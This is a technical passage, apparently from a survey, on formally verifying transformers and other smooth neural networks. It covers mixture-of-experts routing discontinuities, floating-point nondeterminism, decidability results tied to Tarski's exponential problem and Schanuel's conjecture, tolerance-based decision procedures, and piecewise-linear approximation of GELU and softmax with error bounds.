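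A second experiment compared ways of ordering the queue on the two-layer transformer, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per image. Hong and colleagues ranked branches by how much the associated neurons influenced the output, as estimated by the attribution method SHAP, and penalised long path conditions. This ordering changed 60 labels out of 100, compared with 56 for first-in-first-out, and cut the median time from 467.7 to 230.1 seconds. These times exclude the SHAP computation, which the researchers did not log.

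Most of this gain seems to come from the penalty rather than the influence scores. Ranking by path length alone also changed 60 labels, with a median of 238.5 seconds, while ranking by influence alone changed only 40. The solver does matter, since random values for the same pixel changed only 1% to 5% of labels.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Some results come from parameter sweeps rather than a single setting fixed in advance, so they partly reflect tuning. The SHAP ranking depends on the choice of background images. Any change from the model's original label counts as a success, even if that label was wrong, so the figures don't measure robustness on correctly classified images. The transformers are also much smaller than full-scale vision transformers.

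If the label also changes in the original model, the input is a counterexample, regardless of the approximations used to find it. A failed search doesn't prove that there are no counterexamples. In the ordering study, all 40 failures of the best setting were timeouts. Even an empty queue wouldn't prove that none exists, because the solver treats attention weights as constants and may wrongly discard a feasible branch.

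The tester also examines only one input at a time. DeepCheck, the tool for ReLU networks, could use the solver to search a whole path for a wrong label, because the outputs along a path were affine. Hong and colleagues use the solver only to find an input that takes the other branch, so the labels of all other inputs on that path remain unknown. They describe their method as a search for concrete label changes, not a verifier.

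### Expert routing

Some language models contain branches that do change the function. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part of a block with many parallel feed-forward networks, the experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. In *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) analyse the standard design, in which the router computes an affine score zᵢ(x) for each expert i and keeps the k highest. Softmax turns these k scores into weights, and the layer returns the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs Eᵢ(x).

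The router selects a set S of experts for input x when zᵢ(x) > zⱼ(x) for every i in S and every j outside it. These linear inequalities divide the router's input space into finitely many polyhedral cells. If the experts are smooth, the layer is smooth inside each cell. At a boundary, expert j replaces expert i. Their scores are equal there, so both have the same weight g, and the output jumps by g · (Eⱼ(x) − Eᵢ(x)). If g is 0.2 and the experts' outputs are 1 and 3, the jump is 0.4. The affine pieces of a ReLU network always meet at their boundaries, but this layer can jump because two experts can have different outputs where their scores are equal.

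Tran Huu and colleagues prove that a randomly drifting input almost surely leaves its cell through a tie between exactly two experts. They also propose blending in experts whose scores are near the cutoff, which makes the layer continuous again.

Each of the 61 layers in the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 routed experts and activates 6 of them per token (DeepSeek, 2026). In the first three layers, a fixed function of the token's identity picks the experts, so small changes to the vectors don't change the choice. Each of the other 58 layers has about 4.28 × 10¹² possible sets of 6 experts, so a single token has more than 10⁷³² possible routing patterns, compared with about 2 × 10⁹⁰ activation patterns for an ACAS Xu network. Both counts may include patterns that no input can produce.

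DeepSeek-V4-Pro has other branches that change its function. In about half of its layers, a query attends to nearby tokens and to only the 1,024 highest-scoring compressed entries for earlier text. The model also clamps SwiGLU, keeping the linear factor between −10 and 10 and the gate at or below 10. Clamping makes the neuron affine in the layer's input, but only at extreme values, where the gate is held constant at its cap.

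Fixing the routing pattern simplifies the network much less than fixing a ReLU path does. Each cell's formula still contains softmax, SwiGLU and RMSNorm, so it is as hard to analyse as the formula of a transformer without experts. The cells are polyhedral in the router's input, but attention and normalisation curve their boundaries in the model's input space, so linear programming can't in general test whether a routing pattern is feasible.

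An analysis can't ignore the routing either. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) found that interventions changed at least one later set of experts in 91.5% of cases in a Qwen model and 83.5% in a Gemma model. On eight of these conditions, a prediction from derivatives had a mean absolute error of 0.05692 for the Qwen model with 5 derivative steps and 0.05691 with 20. This fits the geometry of the cells, because derivatives describe how the function changes within a cell, and taking more of them there can't reveal the size of a jump at the boundary.

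### Choosing the next token

Under greedy decoding, a program picks the highest-scoring token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This choice is also a maximum over a list, but unlike the row maximum in softmax, it determines the result. If we vary the prompt's vectors continuously, the generated text stays the same until the two highest scores cross at some step. The text can be completely different from that token on.

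DeepSeek's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows more than 10⁵¹⁰ continuations of 100 tokens. Each continuation has a path condition, which requires its token to outscore all others at every step. The scores are the outputs of the whole model, so testing one path condition means analysing the model once per generated token. A query about a single step doesn't need this branch at all, because "token A outscores token B" is an ordinary output constraint. (Real prompts consist of discrete tokens, which allows enumeration in small cases.)

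The experts a mixture-of-experts model uses affect how it ranks tokens. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added noise to a model's routing while keeping its weights and input text the same. As the noise grew, the token that originally ranked first fell lower, and the sets of the 20 highest-ranked tokens overlapped less.

### Does floating-point arithmetic restore the paths?

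Computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits, so a network run on a computer has finitely many possible inputs, even if its formula is analytic. We could treat each input as its own cell and the output there as a constant affine function. All five properties of ReLU paths would then hold trivially, because a single point is a polyhedron and running the network gives the exact output at that point.

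This idea is practical for one neuron, because GELU has only 65,536 possible inputs in a 16-bit format and a computer can tabulate them all. But a layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes 7,168 numbers at each position. At 16 bits each, there are 2¹¹⁴⁶⁸⁸ possible combinations, or more than 10³⁴⁵²⁴. Path-by-path proofs work for ReLU networks because one linear check covers infinitely many inputs, but if each cell holds a single input, checking every cell means testing every input.

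Larger cells would help if rounded outputs followed a simple pattern, but rounding errors are irregular. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 in BF16 gives 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258, so the result of a sum depends on the order of addition. Many programs keep running totals in a more precise format, which reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.

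The trained model doesn't specify the order of summation. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026), the order in fast implementations varies with the shape of the computation, so the same prompt can produce different text depending on which other requests share its batch. The same weights can therefore define several finite functions, each with its own cells.

The differences matter most near ties. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same texts in a generation program and a training program. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different choice in at least one layer. When the training program reused the choices recorded from the generation program, the divergence between the two programs' token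 probabilities fell from 1.5 × 10⁻³ to 7.5 × 10⁻⁴. A model without expert routing had a divergence of 6.4 × 10⁻⁴, so most of the extra divergence in the mixture-of-experts model came from different routing.

Rounding can also change which token a model chooses. Du, Khan and Zhou (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared two 16-bit formats on identical hardware and found that 49% to 100% of prompts gave different outputs, depending on the model and benchmark. Whether a token changed depended mainly on how large the gap between the two highest scores was relative to the rounding error in that gap. Higher precision makes such changes rarer. For one 7-billion-parameter model, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that over 90% of outputs diverged across configurations in BF16, but only 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic.

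Engineers can remove the ambiguity by fixing the order of summation. DeepSeek designed its routines so that a token's output is bit-for-bit identical wherever the token sits in a batch. This makes the network a single finite function but doesn't reduce the number of cells. A practical proof still has to reason about the real-valued formula and bound the rounding error separately. For a mixture-of-experts model, that bound must also account for near-ties between experts, where a tiny error can make the output jump.

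## Whether exact verification is still possible

A query about a smooth transformer can be written as one long formula. Exact verification is possible if some algorithm can take any such formula and correctly report, after finitely many steps, whether it has a solution. Logicians call a class of formulas decidable if such an algorithm exists. Whether one exists depends on which functions the formulas contain.

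### Four levels of arithmetic

A network becomes a formula when every intermediate value has a variable and every operation has an equation. For RMSNorm, where r is the root mean square, the conditions are r > 0, r² = (x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε and yᵢ · r = gᵢ · xᵢ, which contain only sums and products. A softmax weight satisfies pⱼ · (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)) = exp(sⱼ), and a SiLU neuron satisfies y · (exp(z) + 1) = z · exp(z). GELU needs the error function, an integral that appears in the formula for Φ.

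| Arithmetic in the formula | Components | Is exact verification decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | ReLU | yes |
| Polynomials, division and roots | squared ReLU, ReGLU, dot products, RMSNorm, ReLU attention | yes |
| The same with exponentials | sigmoid, tanh, SiLU, SwiGLU, softmax | unknown, but yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true |
| The same with the error function | GELU, GeGLU | unknown |

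A network belongs to the level of its most demanding component. A transformer with SwiGLU, softmax and RMSNorm is on the third level, and one with exact GELU is on the fourth. Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects*, sort activation functions similarly, placing SiLU among those that need exponentials and GELU in a larger class. Hendrycks and Gimpel's sigmoid approximation to GELU needs only exponentials, so a model that uses it instead of exact GELU is on the third level.

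### Polynomials and roots

Exact verification is still possible for squared ReLU, ReGLU, RMSNorm and ReLU attention, even though they are not piecewise affine, because Alfred Tarski proved that the real field is decidable. His algorithm decides whether any statement built from real variables, addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives and the quantifiers "there is" and "for all" is true. It removes the variables one at a time. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" is true exactly when b² ≥ 4c, which does not contain x. Once all the variables are gone, only comparisons between known numbers remain.

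Exact verification gets harder beyond ReLU. ReLU verification is NP-complete, and a short activation pattern serves as the proposed solution. With squared ReLU, a single neuron outputs 2 only when its input is √2, whose digits never end. Numbers can also become too long to write down, since fifty successive squarings turn 2 into a number with more than 10¹⁵ binary digits.

Problems of this kind have their own complexity class, ∃ℝ, which contains every problem that can be quickly translated into asking whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes all of NP and is probably larger. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), verification is at least as hard as every problem in ∃ℝ for many common non-linear activation functions.

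*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) covers networks that may also pass values on unchanged. If the activation function is a non-linear polynomial, verification is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning it belongs to the class ∃ℝ and is among the hardest problems in it. Verification is ∃ℝ-hard if the function only coincides with such a polynomial on some interval, as squared ReLU does. It is also ∃ℝ-hard for several functions related to the exponential, but the matching upper bound is missing because polynomials can't express these functions.

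### Tarski's exponential function problem

In the 1950s Tarski asked whether the real field remains decidable when formulas may also contain the exponential function, and the question is still open. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that the answer is yes if and only if verification is decidable for neural networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the less common NLReLU(z) = ln(ReLU(z) + 1).

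One direction is a translation from networks to formulas. Put SiLU into the two-neuron network from earlier, which then computes s(x) = SiLU(x) − SiLU(x − 1), and ask whether s ever exceeds 1.1. The query becomes

u · (exp(x) + 1) = x · exp(x),

v · (exp(x − 1) + 1) = (x − 1) · exp(x − 1),

u − v > 1.1.

Any algorithm that decides formulas with exponentials would report that these three conditions have no common solution, because s peaks at about 1.096, near x = 2.97. Isac and colleagues apply this translation to sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, following *Verisig* (2018), which used it for the sigmoid. The translation also works for softmax, dot products and RMSNorm. A positive answer to Tarski's question would therefore make exact verification decidable for whole SwiGLU transformers, as long as the prompt has a fixed length.

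The other direction starts from a verifier for networks and uses it to decide formulas. Take the formula x · x = 2 with x > 1. No neuron in these networks multiplies two inputs, but logarithms turn the product into a sum, 2 · ln(x) = ln(2). NLReLU supplies the logarithms, since NLReLU(x − 1) equals ln(x) whenever x is at least 1. The formula has a solution exactly when the network

2 · NLReLU(x − 1) − NLReLU(1)

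outputs 0 for some x above 1, which it does at √2.

NLReLU is never negative, so on its own it can't produce the negative logarithms of numbers between 0 and 1. Isac and colleagues get around this by inverting sigmoid and tanh. A query can include variables a and b with sigmoid(a) = x and tanh(b) = x. Then ln(x) = a − 2b + NLReLU(x). At x = 0.5, a is 0, b is about 0.549 and NLReLU(x) is about 0.405, which gives −0.693, the logarithm of 0.5. Products that involve negative numbers require a few extra cases for the signs, and y = exp(x) can be written as x = ln(y).

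A gap remains because a verification query concerns only whether a solution exists, while Tarski's problem includes statements that combine "for all" with "there is". Alex Wilkie proved that every formula with exponentials has an equivalent that uses only "there is", but Isac and colleagues know of no general method for computing it. They instead use the work of Angus Macintyre and Wilkie, who showed that an algorithm can find the equivalent for formulas with e(x) = exp(1/(1 + x²)) in place of the exponential. They also showed that if these formulas are decidable, so are those with the full exponential. Networks can express e through the logarithms and products above, which completes the proof.

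### Which transformer components the theorem covers

Isac and colleagues' proof depends on NLReLU, which few networks use, and they hope to eliminate it. The theorem doesn't show that verifying networks with only sigmoid activations is as hard as Tarski's problem. It doesn't cover softmax either. Softmax can be translated into exponentials, but the theorem doesn't show how to express every formula with exponentials as queries about softmax attention.

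For feed-forward SwiGLU networks, a separate short argument gives the reverse direction. A SwiGLU neuron computes SiLU(a) · b. To multiply a non-negative number t by b, the query can include a variable a with the constraint SiLU(a) · 1 = t. A second neuron with the same a then outputs t · b. For negative t, the same construction gives (−t) · b, whose sign can be flipped. Products then make it possible to express the sigmoid of a as SiLU(a)/a, and exp(a) as that sigmoid divided by one minus itself. These steps express e(x) without dividing by zero, since its exponent 1/(1 + x²) is always positive. An algorithm that could verify every SwiGLU network exactly would therefore also solve Tarski's problem.

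Exact GELU is defined using the integral of exp(−v²). According to *Global Complexification of Real Analytic Restricted Log-Exp-Analytic Functions* (2022), no formula built from polynomials and exponentials can define this integral, even if the formula can also use arbitrary analytic functions on bounded boxes. Networks with exact GELU therefore can't be translated into the formulas of Tarski's problem, and a positive answer to that problem wouldn't settle whether verifying these networks is decidable.

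### Schanuel's conjecture and exact ties

Macintyre and Wilkie also proved that the real field with the exponential is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Kojelis and Lutz (2026), in *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture*, call the conjecture a famous unsolved problem. The conjecture is that if complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ are linearly independent over the rationals, then the 2n numbers z₁, …, zₙ, exp(z₁), …, exp(zₙ) include at least n that are algebraically independent. Numbers are linearly independent over the rationals if no sum of rational multiples of them is zero unless all the multiples are zero, and algebraically independent if they satisfy no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients.

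With z₁ = 1 and z₂ = iπ, the four numbers are 1, iπ, e and −1. The conjecture then implies that e and π are algebraically independent. Nobody has proved even the much weaker statement that e + π is irrational.

Such statements matter for verification when the true maximum equals the bound to be proved. Sufficiently tight numerical bounds can show that s stays below 1.1, since its true maximum is 1.096. But a network that computes sigmoid(x) + sigmoid(−x) outputs exactly 1 everywhere, so numerical bounds may not be able to prove that its output never exceeds 1. They may shrink to 1.001 and then to 1.00001 but never reach 1. Algebra proves the claim directly, since with y = exp(x) the output is y/(y + 1) + 1/(y + 1) = 1.

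A network's maximum could in principle equal the threshold by coincidence, with no such algebraic reason, and then neither more digits nor more algebra would end the search. Roughly speaking, Schanuel's conjecture rules out these coincidences. If it is true, an algorithm could alternate between computing more digits and looking for an algebraic proof of equality, and one of the two would eventually succeed. A proof of the conjecture would therefore guarantee an answer to every query, but not a fast one, because the formulas include all those with polynomials alone, which already makes the problem ∃ℝ-hard.

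### Finitely many curved pieces

Smooth networks keep a weaker form of the finiteness that ReLU networks have, whether or not their verification is decidable.

Wilkie's theorem implies that any set of real numbers described by a formula built from arithmetic, comparisons and the exponential is a finite union of intervals and points. Logicians call this property o-minimality. In higher dimensions, it implies that every set described by such a formula has finitely many connected components, or separate pieces. Analytic functions in general don't guarantee this finiteness. Sine, for example, is analytic but positive on infinitely many separate intervals.

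For the SiLU version of the two-neuron network, the inputs with an output above 1.05 form one piece, the interval from about 2.13 to about 4.60. For a transformer with SwiGLU, softmax and RMSNorm and a fixed prompt length, the input vectors on which "Paris" outscores every other token form finitely many pieces, because a formula with exponentials describes them. This is still true with expert routing and clamping, because the formula may contain comparisons.

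These pieces are less useful than ReLU cells because their walls are generally curved and the network isn't affine inside them. There may also be very many of them. Askold Khovanskii's bound on the number of isolated solutions to equations with k exponentials of linear functions contains the factor 2^(k(k−1)/2). For a layer of 3,072 SiLU neurons, that factor is 2^(4,717,056), compared with 2^(3,072) on/off patterns for the same number of ReLUs. The bound is only an upper limit, and the true number could be far smaller.

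No known algorithm is guaranteed to find the pieces, either. Even deciding whether any exist, for example whether the forbidden token scores highest on some input, is a verification query on the third level of the table.

Exact GELU needs a more general result than Wilkie's theorem for the exponential, because exponentials can't define the error function. That result concerns Pfaffian chains, which are lists of functions in which each derivative is a polynomial in the variables, the function itself and functions earlier in the list. The function exp(−z²/2) can start a chain because its derivative is −z times itself, and Φ can come next because its derivative is exp(−z²/2) divided by √(2π). According to *Definably complete and Baire structures and Pfaffian closure* (2008), Khovanskii's work shows that a later theorem of Wilkie's applies to the real field with any Pfaffian chain added, so the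 resulting structure is o-minimal. The inputs on which a GELU transformer scores a given token highest therefore also form finitely many pieces. Sine and cosine can't form a chain on the whole line, because the derivative of each involves the other and so neither can come first.

Formulas that contain the sine function can express questions that no algorithm can settle, because the function's evenly spaced zeros make it possible to pick out the whole numbers. Transformers that use sines to encode positions avoid this problem because they take sines only of fixed numbers, so the resulting values are constants.

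### Verification with a tolerance

If exact ties are the obstacle, we can ask for an answer that may be wrong near a tie. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, make this precise. The user supplies a formula, a bounded range for every variable and a tolerance δ greater than zero. The procedure returns one of two answers:

- "unsat": the formula has no solution.
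- "δ-sat": the formula has a solution once every equation f = 0 in it is loosened to |f| ≤ δ.

When both statements are true, either answer is acceptable. Gao and colleagues prove that this problem is decidable for all functions that a program can compute to any required accuracy. These include exponentials, Φ and even the sine.

The proof uses a grid, which can be illustrated with g, the GELU version of the two-neuron network. The query is whether g reaches 1.12 for some x between −10 and 10, with δ = 0.001. The slope of g is never steeper than 1, so moving x by 0.00025 changes g by at most 0.00025, a quarter of δ. The procedure evaluates g to within δ/8 at 80,001 points spaced 0.00025 apart. The highest value is about 1.113, and g cannot reach 1.12 between grid points, so the answer is "unsat", which proves that g stays below 1.12 on the whole range. If the threshold had been exactly equal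 to the peak, the procedure would still have stopped and given one of the two answers.

The grid guarantees an answer but is impractical. With two inputs at the same spacing, it would have 6.4 billion points, and a large language model has thousands of numbers at each position. Gao and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete for formulas with exponentials and trigonometric functions, so no method is likely to be fast in the worst case.

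An "unsat" answer is a full proof that the original formula has no solution, while a "δ-sat" answer may describe either a real failure or a near miss. Gao and colleagues argue that a near miss is also a reason for concern, because a system that a tiny disturbance would make unsafe is hardly safe in practice. This is convincing when δ applies only to the network's final output. But if the formula has a separate equation for every neuron, each equation gets its own slack. In a layer of 3,072 neurons with output weights of 0.02, a slack of 0.001 per neuron can move an output by 0.06. The loosened formula then allows networks that differ from the one in use, so a "δ-sat" answer is weaker evidence of a problem.

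### The promise gap

Bournez and colleagues define δ-robust verification slightly differently. The verifier must answer "yes" if some allowed input brings the output within δ of the failure region, the set of outputs that count as failures, and "no" if every allowed input keeps it more than 2δ away. The definition includes a promise that one of these two cases holds, so the verifier may answer either way if the closest output lies between δ and 2δ from the failure region (the promise gap).

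This example uses g again, with outputs of 1.12 or more counted as failures, and drops the requirement in Bournez and colleagues' definition that inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. The highest output is about 1.113, which is about 0.007 below the failure threshold. The table shows which answers each definition allows, where "yes" means "δ-sat" and "no" means "unsat".

| Tolerance δ | Gao and colleagues | Bournez and colleagues |
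|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | either | yes |
| 0.005 | no | either |
| 0.001 | no | no |

At δ = 0.01, a δ-robust verifier must report a failure for g, although g has none. A "yes" shows only that some output comes within 2δ of the failure region. The verifier must return "yes" whenever an output comes within δ of that region, so a "no" is still a proof that there is no failure.

Bournez and colleagues prove that δ-robust verification is NP-complete for networks with at most six neurons per hidden layer and any number of layers. The result holds for GELU, SiLU, sigmoid, tanh and any other activation function that is continuous, is not a polynomial, and has a continuous, non-zero derivative at some point, provided a computer can evaluate the function and bound its steepness in polynomial time. Isac and colleagues mention an earlier proof that approximate verification is NP-complete for a wide class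 of activation functions, so Bournez and colleagues mainly add that the problem is hard even for very narrow networks.

The gap makes solutions quick to check. Someone proposes an input with a moderate number of digits, and the checker computes the network's output to within δ/4. It accepts the input if the computed output is within 1.5δ of the failure region. If the true output is within δ of the region, the computed distance is at most 1.25δ, and if it is more than 2δ away, the computed distance is over 1.75δ, so numerical error can't cause a wrong verdict in either case.

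Bournez and colleagues show that the problem is also NP-hard by imitating ReLU networks of width four, for which they prove NP-hardness separately. A smooth neuron can approximately copy a number by using only a tiny, almost straight part of its curve. For example, 200 · GELU(0.01x) is about 1.008 at x = 1, and smaller steps copy more accurately. A smooth neuron can also imitate ReLU if its input is large, since GELU(100z)/100 is always within 0.0017 of ReLU(z). Four neurons copy the current values and two others imitate a ReLU, for a total of six. The result doesn't predict how long a verifier will take on a trained model, because the proof chooses weights that make GELU behave like ReLU, and trained weights may not do this.

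Verifying GELU networks with a tolerance is therefore in the same complexity class as verifying ReLU networks exactly. However, the user must choose δ in advance, restrict the inputs to a bounded range and accept that some reported failures may not exist. For a language model, the loss of exactness near ties is small if δ is comparable to the rounding error, since rounding can already determine which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

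Bournez and colleagues say that their conditions don't cover softmax or attention. Gao and colleagues' decidability theorem covers both, because softmax consists of exponentials, sums and division by a positive number. A tolerant decision procedure therefore exists for a complete transformer with a fixed prompt length and bounded inputs.

Exact verification also requires a limit on how many times the network runs. Bournez and colleagues study ReLU networks of width four that receive their own output as the next input. If the number of runs has no limit, no algorithm can decide whether such a network ever reaches a failure region. Nor can any algorithm approximate the network's most extreme output to within an error just under a quarter of the output range.

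## Replacing smooth functions with line segments

A verifier with a tolerance still needs a practical way to handle curves, because a grid of test points becomes too large with more than a few input variables. One approach is to replace each curve with a chain of straight segments. This turns a GELU feed-forward network into a piecewise linear network whose paths have all five properties of ReLU paths. But those properties hold for the replacement, so a proof about the original network must also bound the difference between the two.

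### The error of one segment

Suppose a chord joins the points at a and a + h on the graph of a smooth function f. The chord is never further than Mh²/8 from the curve, where M is the largest value of |f″| between a and a + h.

To prove this, pick any x strictly between a and b and consider

d(t) = f(t) − chord(t) − c · (t − a)(t − b),

where the constant c makes d(x) equal to zero. The function d is also zero at a and b. Between two zeros of a smooth function, its slope is zero somewhere, so d′ has at least two zeros and d″ has at least one, at some point ξ. The chord is straight and contributes nothing to d″, so f″(ξ) − 2c = 0. The error at x is therefore f″(ξ)/2 · (x − a)(x − b). The size of (x − a)(x − b) is at most h²/4, which it reaches at the midpoint, and the bound follows.

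For GELU, f″(x) = φ(x) · (2 − x²), where φ is the standard normal density. Its absolute value is largest at zero, where it is 2φ(0), or about 0.798. Keeping the error to at most 0.01 allows segments of length √(8 × 0.01 / 0.798), or about 0.317, so the range from −4 to 4 needs 26 equal segments. Keeping it to at most 0.001 requires 80. Because the error shrinks with the square of the segment length, reducing it a hundredfold requires about ten times as many segments.

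Equal-length segments are inefficient because GELU bends mostly near zero. Its second derivative is about −0.108 at 2 and −0.002 at 4. Breakpoints at ±0.1, ±0.42, ±0.79, ±2.33 and ±4 give nine segments that also stay within 0.01 of the curve. An error of 0.001 requires about 30 segments of unequal length, compared with 80 of equal length.

Beyond ±4, GELU is almost straight, so two more pieces, 0 on the left and x on the right, cover the rest of the line. The error there is at most 4 · Φ(−4), about 0.00013. With a tolerance of 0.01, these outer pieces can start at ±2.8, and 18 segments of equal width cover the middle.

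Kern and colleagues treat GELU's tails the same way, using a binary search to find where the straight lines come within the tolerance. In the middle they use polynomials instead of line segments. Six pieces of degree 15 bring the proven error down to 10⁻¹⁰, which would take roughly 100,000 line segments. But linear programming can't handle polynomial pieces, so methods that rely on it need the extra segments.

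### When a proof carries over

As with the ReLU copy of a GELU network, a proof about the replacement applies to the original network only if it leaves a margin at least as large as a proven bound on the difference between their outputs. Let N(x) be an output of the original network, P(x) the same output of the replacement, and B the bound on their difference over all allowed inputs. If P(x) never exceeds c − B on those inputs, then N(x) never exceeds c.

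If instead P exceeds c + B at some input, N exceeds c there, and the input is a real counterexample. If the highest value of P lies between c − B and c + B, the replacement doesn't settle the question. The analyst can run the original network on the input the solver found and, if the network doesn't fail there, try again with shorter segments. When a query compares the outputs for two labels, each output can be off by B, so the query requires a margin of 2B unless there is a direct bound on the error in their difference.

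The two-neuron network with GELU, g(x) = GELU(x) − GELU(x − 1), peaks at about 1.113. If the line segments replacing each GELU are off by at most ε, the network's output is off by at most 2ε. The table gives the figures for two claims, using segments of equal width from −4 to 4 and straight lines outside that range.

| Claim | Segments per neuron | Peak of the replacement | Error bound 2ε | Sum |
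|---|---|---|---|---|
| g is at most 1.2 | 13 | 1.107 | 0.076 | 1.183 |
| g is at most 1.12 | 44 | 1.112 | 0.007 | 1.119 |

Both sums are below the claimed limit, so both proofs carry over. The distance from the true peak to the limit is about 13 times smaller for the second claim. The number of segments needed grows as one over the square root of that distance, so it goes to infinity as the limit approaches the peak.

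The example is slightly lucky because, near x = 2, the chords run below the first GELU and above the second, which makes the replacement peak lower than g. In general, its peak could be 2ε higher than g's. To choose a number of segments that is sure to be enough, we have to leave room for 4ε, which would take 18 and 62 segments.

Hardware engineers also replace smooth functions with segments, to save time and energy. Belano and colleagues describe a method that trains a small ReLU network to imitate a function and then stores the result as a table, so that each evaluation takes one look-up, one multiplication and one addition. Even if a chip using this method scores well on sample data, extending a proof about the segments to the exact function still requires B. But if the model runs only on that chip, it computes with the segments, so the proof applies to it directly, apart from rounding.

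### More pieces, more patterns

A continuous chain of 26 segments equals a straight line plus 25 ReLUs, one for each bend, all applied to the same sum. An unmodified verifier for ReLU networks can therefore analyse it. The 25 ReLUs switch on in a fixed order as the sum increases, so only 26 of their 2²⁵ on/off patterns can occur.

The number of segments per neuron grows slowly with accuracy, but the maximum number of patterns in a layer is that number raised to the power of the number of neurons. A layer of 4,096 neurons with 26 segments each has up to 26⁴⁰⁹⁶ patterns, or about 10⁵⁷⁹⁵. The same layer with ReLU has up to 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 10¹²³³. With nine unequal segments per neuron, the count is still about 10³⁹⁰⁸, and with 80 it is about 10⁷⁷⁹⁵.

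These counts are upper limits, as they are for ReLU. If a query covers only small changes to one input, each neuron's sum stays within a short interval. An interval of length 0.3 contains at most one breakpoint of the 26-segment version, so each neuron has at most two pieces and the count drops back to at most 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. This reduction disappears for wider input regions and in later layers, where the sums vary more.

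### How errors grow through layers

In a deep network, each layer after the first receives inputs that already contain small approximation errors from the layers before it. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, so it can multiply an input error by at most L. GELU's Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope, about 1.129, which occurs at an input of √2.

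Let s be a neuron's sum in the original network and ŝ its sum in the replacement, and let p be the piecewise linear version of GELU. Then

|p(ŝ) − GELU(s)| ≤ |p(ŝ) − GELU(ŝ)| + |GELU(ŝ) − GELU(s)| ≤ ε + 1.129 · |ŝ − s|.

The difference between the sums is at most S · E, where E is the largest error in the previous layer's outputs and S is the largest sum of the absolute values of the weights into any one neuron. The error after each layer is therefore at most 1.129 · S · E + ε.

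Suppose that each neuron has 500 incoming weights of size 0.02, so that S is 10, and that ε is 0.01. The bound is 0.01 after the first layer, 0.12 after the second, 1.4 after the third and 15.8 after the fourth. Keeping the bound at 0.01 after four layers would require an ε of about 0.000006, which takes more than 1,000 equal segments per neuron.

Such bounds assume that every error has the worst possible sign at every layer. Kern and colleagues note that estimates from Lipschitz constants may be too conservative, and instead track the difference between the original and approximate networks layer by layer. They use polynomials rather than line segments, but errors pass through the layers in the same way. For a GELU digit classifier with four layers of 256 neurons, they proved an error bound of 0.0003 with polynomials of degree 119. With six layers, the bound was 0.046.

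The result was worse for the largest of their CIFAR-10 networks, where the proven bound was 85.6 even though outputs on sample images ranged only from −14.7 to 20.3. Polynomials of degree 247 lowered the bound to 18.6, which is still about half that range. Hardly any proof about such a replacement would have enough margin to carry over to the original network.

### Softmax from a maximum and a sigmoid

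Softmax depends on all the scores at once, so a chain of segments can't replace it directly. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, reduce it to a maximum, which is already piecewise linear, and a sigmoid, which has only one input. Dividing the numerator and denominator of softmax by exp(zᵢ) gives

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(zⱼ − zᵢ)) = sigmoid(zᵢ − Lᵢ),

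where the sum runs over all j other than i and Lᵢ is the logarithm of Σ exp(zⱼ) over the same j. Let mᵢ be the highest of the other n − 1 scores. The sum of exponentials is at least its largest term and at most n − 1 times that term, so Lᵢ lies between mᵢ and mᵢ + log(n − 1). Therefore

sigmoid(zᵢ − mᵢ − log(n − 1)) ≤ pᵢ ≤ sigmoid(zᵢ − mᵢ).

(The paper's main text has a plus sign before log(n − 1), but the proof in its appendix requires a minus.)

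The last step replaces the sigmoid with segments that are accurate to δ. Athavale and colleagues used 35 segments for a δ of 0.005 and cut off the tails where the sigmoid comes within δ of 0 or 1. Their approximate softmax is the lower bound minus δ. For the highest-scoring entry, they prove that it differs from the true softmax by at most

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ.

| Number of scores n | 2 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
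|---|---|---|---|---|
| First term of the error bound | 0 | 0.172 | 0.5 | 0.939 |

Adding segments reduces only δ, because the first term comes from using the highest rival score in place of all the rivals. Suppose the highest of 1,000 scores leads the next by 3.45. Its weight is about 0.97 if the other 998 are far behind, but about 0.03 if all 999 rivals are tied. The approximation gives the same weight in both cases because its inputs are the same.

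The paper applies the construction to classifiers with two to five outputs, where the softmax supplies the network's confidence in its answer. The property to prove is that two similar inputs get the same label whenever the network's confidence in one of them exceeds a threshold κ. For fairness, the two inputs differ in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, and are close in everything else. Athavale and colleagues join two copies of the network and pass the query to Marabou, a verifier for piecewise linear networks. With an error bound of b, they prove the property for a threshold of κ − b to conclude it for κ, which is another instance of the transfer condition.

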